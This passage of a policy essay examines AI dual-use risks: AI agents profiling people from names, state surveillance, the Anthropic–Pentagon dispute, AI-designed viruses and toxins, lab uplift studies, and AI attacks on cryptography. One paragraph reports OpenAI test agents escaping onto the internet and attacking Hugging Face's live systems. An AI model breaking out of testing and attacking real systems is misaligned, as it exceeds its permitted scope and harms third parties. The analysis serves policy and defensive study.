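Once a government has a person's name, an AI agent can assemble a profile. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer. In a test on 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, it found an average of 68 facts about each person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that about 92 per cent were correct. In a separate test on computer scientists, human experts spent 18 minutes on each person and found about 15 facts, all correct. The agent is less reliable than the experts but finds much more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cost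 less than $3 a person.

The agent inferred some of those facts, which weren't written down anywhere. One volunteer had posted about cafes near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. From the pattern of these posts, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how much money the volunteer had.

Language models could already do simpler versions of this several years ago. Robin Staab and colleagues, whose results Thees and colleagues summarise, had models guess details such as people's location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The models were right up to 85 per cent of the time, and worked about 240 times as fast as human investigators at a hundredth of the cost. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, and someone who watched *Twin Peaks* after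 school is probably in their late forties. An attentive person could make the same guesses, but no police force has enough staff to make them about a whole country.

### Choosing whom to act on

Even an accurate system produces many false suspects when it searches everyone. Suppose a government is looking for 30,000 people among 300 million, and its software flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 27,000 of the people it wants and about 3 million others, so fewer than one in a hundred suspects will be a real target. If a better model cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about one in twelve would be a real target.

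A police force that has to prove its cases in court would waste most of its time on such a list, but a government that doesn't care about mistakes could bar all 3 million people from travelling. High error rates therefore protect people less in countries with weaker courts.

Governments were already using or buying tools for this stage in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of any who appeared to support Hamas. The next month US immigration authorities gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million, partly to help them select people to deport. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each person's address is to be current.

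The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported in 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. That September, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its cloud and AI services after reports that the unit had stored recordings of millions of phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool, apparently for the Chinese authorities, for monitoring protests against China in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download.

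Hungary shows how much still depends on the last stage, when a government has to act against the people it has identified. In 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't punish them. The police could perhaps have identified many of the marchers with the software, but the government would then have had to fine a huge number of people a year before an election.

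### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Most reports on surveillance tools describe what a government bought, with little about whether it worked. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the tools' effect in China. They used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to a summary in ScienceBlog.

The economists first found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. Comparing places with and without the technology would show little about whether it reduces unrest, because places with more unrest may differ in many other ways. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are and which the police don't control. Where the police had already bought more AI, weather that usually encourages unrest led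 to less of it. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, which suggests that the police technology was responsible.

Police forces with more AI later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if software was replacing people who did surveillance.

The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract with police in a place with above-average recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49 per cent more software products, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that other AI firms lost out. They call the resulting cycle an "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens the regime, whose purchases then improve the AI.

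The study doesn't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Its weather-based method measures the effect on ordinary local protests, so the results might not hold in a national crisis. Still, the study is strong evidence that surveillance AI can suppress dissent, and that it could do so years before ChatGPT existed. It also weakens the idea that repressive governments will fall behind because they stifle innovation.

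### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued three memos on AI on 9 January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the resulting agenda as "wartime-speed". In his strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth starts from the president's policy of keeping America dominant in AI. He treats military AI as a race and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. This is also an argument that delay is harmful, but the feared harm is military.

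A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless it is set by statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth also ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

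Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a later court opinion that describes them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept all lawful uses.

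Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the company had received compromise wording but thought it would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already written on social media that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to letting any company dictate how the military made operational decisions.

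Officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries, or to use a Cold War law to compel its help. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". Sam Altman of OpenAI also sided with Anthropic and suggested that most of the industry had the same limits.

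On 27 February, hours after the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful uses but said the department wouldn't use OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and it cited existing laws. Critics replied that the gaps in those laws were the problem. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced an amendment. The new wording ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. On paper, the Pentagon had accepted a limit fairly close to one it had punished Anthropic for demanding, although how much the limit rules out depends heavily on what counts as intentional.

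Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

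In September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing certain national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three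 major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and no army wants a supplier that can veto its operations. A contract is also a weak protection because the government can switch suppliers, as it did here within hours. Anthropic's limit covered only Americans and left out the other 96 per cent of the world's people. But none of this explains why the government needed to brand the company a security risk as well as cancel the contract.

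### What the law leaves open

Parnell's denial and Anthropic's fear could both be justified, because American law prohibits less than most people would guess. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of someone's location records. But an agency can buy similar records from a data broker, and US agencies have maintained that they don't need a warrant for this. The law mainly restricts how the government gets data, and places far fewer limits on how thoroughly it may analyse data it obtained lawfully.

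That gap mattered less when people had to do the analysis. An agency could buy the movements of 12 million phones, but it couldn't afford to pay analysts to study every one. Now AI agents could try to name each phone's owner and work out which church, clinic or political meeting they attend, and every step might count as a lawful use. Amodei says current civil liberties law wasn't written with this ability in mind.

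European law is stricter on paper. It treats data as personal if someone is reasonably likely to identify the individual by any available means. Thees and colleagues argue that cheap AI agents make such identification more likely, so data that companies sell as anonymous may legally be personal. But European governments have broad exemptions for national security, so the rule restricts companies more than intelligence agencies.

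### Could AI protect liberty instead?

In June 2026, in the essay that called for faster drug approval, Amodei also proposed several protections against the misuse of AI by governments:

- Congress should close the data-broker loophole, so that agencies can't buy Americans' data in bulk and analyse it for domestic surveillance or policing.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a fine, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.
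- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps through an off switch that judges control.
- The government should never use fully autonomous weapons against people at home.

He also wants more checks on AI companies, because he doesn't think either companies or governments can safely have full control of such powerful systems. His company was in court against the Pentagon when he wrote this, so he had a stake in the subject, but the proposals would limit any supplier's customers in the same way.

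Closing the loophole would be the most useful of these against mass surveillance, but a ban on buying data wouldn't cover what is freely available on the public web. Chen and colleagues' agent built its profiles from that material without buying anything. A fuller law would have to restrict what agencies may do with information, whatever its source. People can use the right to AI advice only once they know the government is acting against them, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know that a computer has added their name to a list.

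Amodei believes that, if democracies act quickly, AI could give people stronger guarantees of liberty than they have ever had. Some small-scale evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues used their agent's reports to help volunteers demand that websites delete pages about them, and the websites complied. Wen and Li found that the records of successful attacks can show which phrases to remove from a document before publishing it. AI that can read large numbers of documents could also help citizens watch the state, for example by letting a local newspaper check every contract a city signs.

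Citizens can use AI to scrutinize their government only if they can get its records. Beraja and colleagues could study Chinese police purchases only because the government had published the contracts. A government can buy or demand data on its citizens, who can't demand the secret police's files in return. If both sides have equally good AI, the side with more data gains more from it. AI is therefore likely to strengthen liberty only where the law makes governments open their own records and keeps them out of private ones.

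### Would slower AI mean less surveillance?

Slowing frontier AI would prevent little of the surveillance described so far. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Thees and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer close to the frontier. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download, so a government with copies will keep them whatever happens to later models. The five scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another, which suggests that the information on the web may now limit results more than model quality does. Police in China got results with facial recognition technology from the 2010s.

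Better models would still help a government in some ways. When Lermen and colleagues let a model reason for longer about each match, it found no more accounts at 90 per cent accuracy. But at 99 per cent accuracy it found 45 per cent of the accounts instead of 36 per cent, and on a harder task with Reddit users its success rate doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. If a government named a million people as its anonymous critics, 100,000 of them would be the wrong people at 90 per cent accuracy, and 10,000 at 99 per cent. Higher accuracy would mean that fewer innocent people suffered, but it would also make it harder for real dissidents to hide.

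Future AI could make the most difference to the last stage, enforcement. Amodei worries about drone armies because trained people are more likely than machines to object to unlawful orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces didn't fire on them. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime fell within months because it could no longer rely on people to enforce its will. Today's AI can read a nation's messages but can't replace its police and soldiers, who can still refuse orders. Delaying the systems that could replace them would preserve that check, which cheap surveillance hasn't yet destroyed.

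Amodei also worries that AI can change completely in the several years that Congress may take to act. Slowing AI development would help with this only if legislators used the extra time. In April 2024, for example, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress could close this loophole at any pace of AI development, without delaying medical treatments.

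Fear of surveillance can also be an argument for developing AI faster. Amodei thinks AI may make some autocracies permanent, and that this makes it more important for democracies to have the most powerful systems. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips, denies them to rivals and requires its members to reject AI-powered repression. A democratic lead in AI might deter an autocracy from attacking its neighbours, but it wouldn't take existing tools away from the autocracy's police. It would protect people in democracies only if their own governments accepted limits like those the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

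## Which other harms come from the same scientific abilities?

Drug developers train AI models to predict toxicity so that they can discard dangerous molecules early. Someone who wants to cause harm can use the same predictions to select those molecules instead. A poison is also easier to design than a medicine, because a medicine has to correct one process without disturbing thousands of others, while a poison only has to disrupt something essential.

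In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company showed that software for designing drugs can also design toxic molecules. Their software normally rewarded useful activity and penalised predicted toxicity. As an exercise for a conference on weapons risks, they made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review put the result in the headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

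The team made none of the molecules, and a predicted poison, like a predicted medicine, is unproven until someone tests it. To make one, an attacker would have to obtain controlled chemicals and survive working with them. Existing nerve agents are already so deadly that a new one would add little. The experiment showed that a helpful tool is easy to redirect toward harm, but it did not come close to showing that AI has given anyone a better weapon.

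Attackers do have one advantage over drug companies, which is that they don't need a regulator's approval. A new drug spends about seven years in human trials, so if AI speeds up discovery for everyone, some harmful uses could arrive years before the cures.

### Viruses designed by AI

In a letter on 10 August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. He wrote that AI had created new viruses for the first time, and that in the wrong hands such work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people (Sanders, 2026). The viruses exist, but they infect bacteria, and none of the three companies made them.

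In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute, used two AI models called Evo to design new viruses. The models learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers started from ΦX174, a virus with 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, and had the models design others of the same kind. The models proposed about 700,000 designs, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and the team built 285, of which 16 worked. One was only about 93 per cent similar to the closest known natural virus, different enough to count as a new species under some guidelines.

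The work had a medical purpose. Doctors can use viruses that kill bacteria against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria become resistant to the viruses too. King and colleagues bred two strains of *E. coli* that ΦX174 couldn't infect. A mixture of the designed viruses soon overcame both strains, while a mixture of natural relatives of ΦX174 overcame neither.

The researchers published their code, the models they had trained further, the virus sequences they had used for that training, and the new genomes. As a safeguard, Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the models' original training data, and earlier tests found that this stopped Evo 2 from designing such viruses. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the safeguard "commendable" but warned that people could partly undo it by training the models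 further. Kovac (2026), in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists*, quotes them as saying that nobody yet knows how easy this would be.

Brian Hie, who supervised the work, defends releasing the models. In Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), he argues that natural pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that tools like Evo improve defences against both. He is probably right about the present. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so releasing it also has to be safe under whatever methods researchers develop later.

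The pause Sanders requested would not have prevented this study. The researchers used versions of Evo far smaller than a frontier chatbot, and they had posted a first draft of their results in September 2025. Rules for biological models would address this danger more directly than slowing down OpenAI would.

### Can AI teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

Few people who want to kill at random have spent years learning biology, and this has probably prevented many attacks. *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a commentary on an essay by Amodei, explains his fear that a capable general-purpose model could coach an untrained attacker through the practical difficulties as well as supply the facts.

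AI models already do very well on written and computer-based biology tasks. The AI evaluator METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as novices with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

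The largest public trial of physical laboratory work found a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet, and half to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

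Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold effect is therefore unlikely for those models, but the trial does not show whether there was any effect.

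Chatbots can't do lab work, but a later analysis makes it less certain that the need for hands-on skill protects us. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's chats and notebooks from a task that required choosing pieces of DNA and then joining them. The original records suggested that 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had joined the pieces, a success rate of 21 per cent. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded.

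The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to 41 per cent. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial with more advanced models could find a larger effect.

The newest test can't settle this. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Experts judged the plans against 14 requirements, but nobody tried them in a laboratory, and the study was too small for statistically significant results. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, which anyone can download, to find out how much danger its own release would add. That comparison is sensible for one company, but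 if every company makes it, each release can look harmless next to the last while the total danger keeps growing.

### Skill, materials and experts

Sceptics can point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s. Its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The cult turned to a nerve agent and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. An attacker has to obtain materials, keep a pathogen alive, produce enough of it and spread it without getting caught. Advice from a chatbot helps with only part of this. MIT Technology Review notes that many scientists consider present safeguards adequate.

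Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "hands-on skill" covers several different abilities. People can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures can take years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. If so, the remaining protection comes mostly from control of materials and from how few people want to cause such harm.

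Trials with novices may also miss the more dangerous people. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone with his training needs no help with basic lab work but might benefit from using AI for more advanced work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now run some biological design programs themselves, which lets experts test far more designs than before.

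Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This forecast is a judgement, and the predicted risk rises less than the benefit because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

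Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the chance of a human-caused pandemic from 1 to 2 per cent a year, and that such a pandemic would kill 20 million people, roughly as many as Covid. The increase adds 200,000 expected deaths a year. That would be terrible, but delaying AI by a year to avoid it would be a mistake if millions of patients died because of the delay. If the pandemic could kill a billion people, the same increase would add 10 million expected deaths a year, and delay could easily be the better choice. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how bad an engineered pandemic could be as on how much AI helps novices.

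### Breaking codes and software

The dual-use problem is clearest in mathematics and computing, because someone who finds an attack can often use it without materials, a laboratory or manual skill.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

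Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the number of bits is therefore far worse than halving the work. Breaking a 128-bit system takes about

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps

A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. At 64 bits it would need 18 seconds. (One step of a real attack takes many computer operations, so both times would be longer in practice.)

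Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one and probably prevented a serious mistake. The same discovery ten years later could have let criminals or spies forge signatures on systems around the world.

In November an internal Claude model produced results on lattice cryptography, the family that includes HAWK. Lattice systems are secure because it is hard to find particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The US government has chosen them as its main replacements for today's encryption, which a large quantum computer could break. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), Anthropic published four papers with machine-checked proofs. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means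 making the keys longer adds much less protection than cryptographers had hoped.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging secret keys and for signatures. The group expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue switching to the new systems (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The older systems may be the more urgent problem. That same week, US officials called for a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026).

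Mythos Preview can also find flaws in ordinary software and write programs to exploit them. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws.

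Such abilities can cause harm without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some agents escaped onto the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that human criminals have begun to misuse AI as well.

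### Why weak encryption helps surveillance

A government could pay AI to read a whole nation's words for a few dollars a person each year, but only if it had them as readable text. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and receiver can read them. To read them, a government usually has to hack or seize phones one at a time, which limits how many people it can watch. If it could break the encryption, it could tap internet cables and read everyone's messages at once.

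Weak encryption also puts old messages at risk. An intelligence agency can store encrypted messages today and wait for a way to read them, so a dissident's message from 2026 could lead to an arrest in 2036. Switching to stronger encryption protects new messages, but not the copies an agency already holds.

A broken signature system could let a government disguise spyware as a genuine software update, though it wouldn't reveal old messages. Ordinary software flaws also help spies get into phones, which gives intelligence agencies a reason to keep flaws secret instead of having them fixed. When they do, everyone who uses the software remains exposed to criminals who find the same flaws.

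### Attack against defence

Whether faster AI makes people safer from these attacks depends on how quickly they can put the defences in place.

| Field | Main defence | How long it takes | Who probably gains from faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Vaccines | About 11 months for Covid | Attackers, unless trials and factories speed up too |
| Made-to-order DNA | Screening by suppliers | Months to update, years to make universal | Attackers, until every supplier screens |
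| Software | Patches | Days to write, weeks to years to install | Whoever has the best model first |
| Cryptography | New standards | A decade or more | Defenders before a system is in use, attackers afterwards |

Designing a vaccine is already quick. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines that December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all the time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made almost no difference. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the total time to 100 days. If infections double every ten days, getting a vaccine 100 days sooner means getting it when only about a thousandth as many people have been infected. AI could contribute most before an outbreak, by helping researchers prepare vaccines against whole families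 of viruses. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks would also work against many airborne viruses, and governments could pay for them now.

An attacker with AI advice still has to get hold of the physical DNA, and screening makes that harder. Suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They had first warned suppliers privately, and updated software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigns most likely to work. So defenders can keep up with AI here if they look for weaknesses before attackers do. The larger gap is that some suppliers don't screen at all, and most countries don't require it.

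Writing the patch is usually a small part of the time it takes to fix a software flaw. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. US intelligence had kept the flaw secret for its own use and then lost control of it. Two months after the patch, the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, because many computers didn't have it installed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. AI can help people write and test patches faster, but a hospital still has to take its machines out of service to install them. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to work out from a new patch which flaw it fixes.

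Defenders may still win in the long run, because a company can find and fix flaws in its own code before releasing it. The dangerous period is when attackers have strong models and the world still runs on old software. Delaying all AI by a year would postpone that period without shortening it, unless people used the year to replace the old software.

Cryptography needs the longest preparation, because banks, phones, satellites and government archives all have to change. The US government originally aimed to finish most of its switch to quantum-resistant systems by 2035. If AI finds a practical attack before then, nobody will be able to replace everything in time, so slower progress in finding attacks could be very valuable.

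Giving defenders a strong model some months before everyone else can help without delaying AI for all users. Anthropic tried to do this with Mythos. The approach works best in software, where a few months is long enough to repair the most widely used programs. The same head start helps much less in biology, because building a vaccine factory or passing a law on DNA screening takes longer than that.

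## Can the benefits be had without the harms?

Giving defenders a head start is one way to get some of AI's benefits while limiting its harms. Four broader strategies have the same aim: building specialised scientific models instead of general ones, developing protective technology first, controlling who can use dangerous abilities, and regulating AI models strictly but their products lightly. If one of them worked completely, nobody would have to weigh the benefits against the harms.

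### Specialised models instead of general ones

AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape but can't hack a bank, deceive its developers or read a nation's email. People could therefore build more tools like it and hold back general-purpose systems.

The best-known proposal of this type is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported more than 1,000 early signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement has since collected over 71,000 signatures.

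The signers don't oppose AI in general. In the statement's preamble, they acknowledge that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), supporters want controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball couldn't see how existing research would continue if developers first had to prove superintelligence safe. Ball also feared that a worldwide ban would need an organisation with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".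 That is a good defence of signing a statement of principle. But a regulator would still have to decide which training runs to stop, and the statement defines superintelligence by what a finished system can do.

For medicine, the bigger problem is that general-purpose agents now do much of the research. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, which had to design small proteins that attach to 15 targets. The models chose where on each target to aim, combined several specialised protein-design programs that anyone can download, and picked the most promising results. This work normally takes experts days or weeks. Outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 attached, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

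When the models worked on all the targets at once for 48 hours, 27 per cent of Mythos Preview's designs and 23 per cent of Opus 4.8's attached to their targets, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. These proteins are a long way from being drugs, but the specialised programs were more useful when a general model ran them.

The two kinds of model are also merging. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) presents a life sciences model that builds on the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5, a general model. Lawmakers writing a ban on general models would have to decide whether it covers GPT‑Rosalind.

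If people gave up general models altogether, they would lose the expert time that these agents save. If designing a protein takes an expert four weeks and testing it takes another four, an agent that does the design in two days cuts the total from 56 days to 30. People would lose less by giving up only *stronger* general models. Opus 4.8 did almost as well as the more capable Mythos Preview, and only Opus succeeded against TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira. This suggests that a ban on superintelligence would leave scientists with very useful agents, though one test can't show how much future models would add.

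Such a ban would help most in preventing loss of control. It would help less in preventing weapons development, because the software that generated 40,000 toxic molecules and the models that designed new viruses were both specialised. It would do almost nothing to limit surveillance, since governments already have copies of general models that are good enough for that purpose.

### Protective technology first

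Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* and called it *differential technological development*. He thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence when it arrived. He therefore recommended trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. In biology, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work that helped attack and defence equally to be generally neutral for security.

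The order in which AI capabilities and safeguards arrive matters. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will be able to guide someone through making a pandemic virus in 2029, but not every DNA supplier will screen its orders until 2032. The world would be exposed for three years. Delaying everything by a year, including the screening, would leave it exposed for just as long and make patients wait an extra year for treatments. If governments instead got the screening finished by 2029, they would close the gap without delaying treatments.

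Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea in *My techno-optimism*, an essay he published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought that its direction mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, and divided defence into four areas:

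- Physical defence on a large scale, such as infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster.
- Defence against disease, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection and vaccines.
- Computer security, including encryption.
- Defence against false information, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom.

The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin argued that people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful ruler to protect them, and cited Switzerland, where mountains have long favoured the defender. Such defence also doesn't require anyone to identify the attackers. For example, a school's ventilation system removes a virus from the air whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal.

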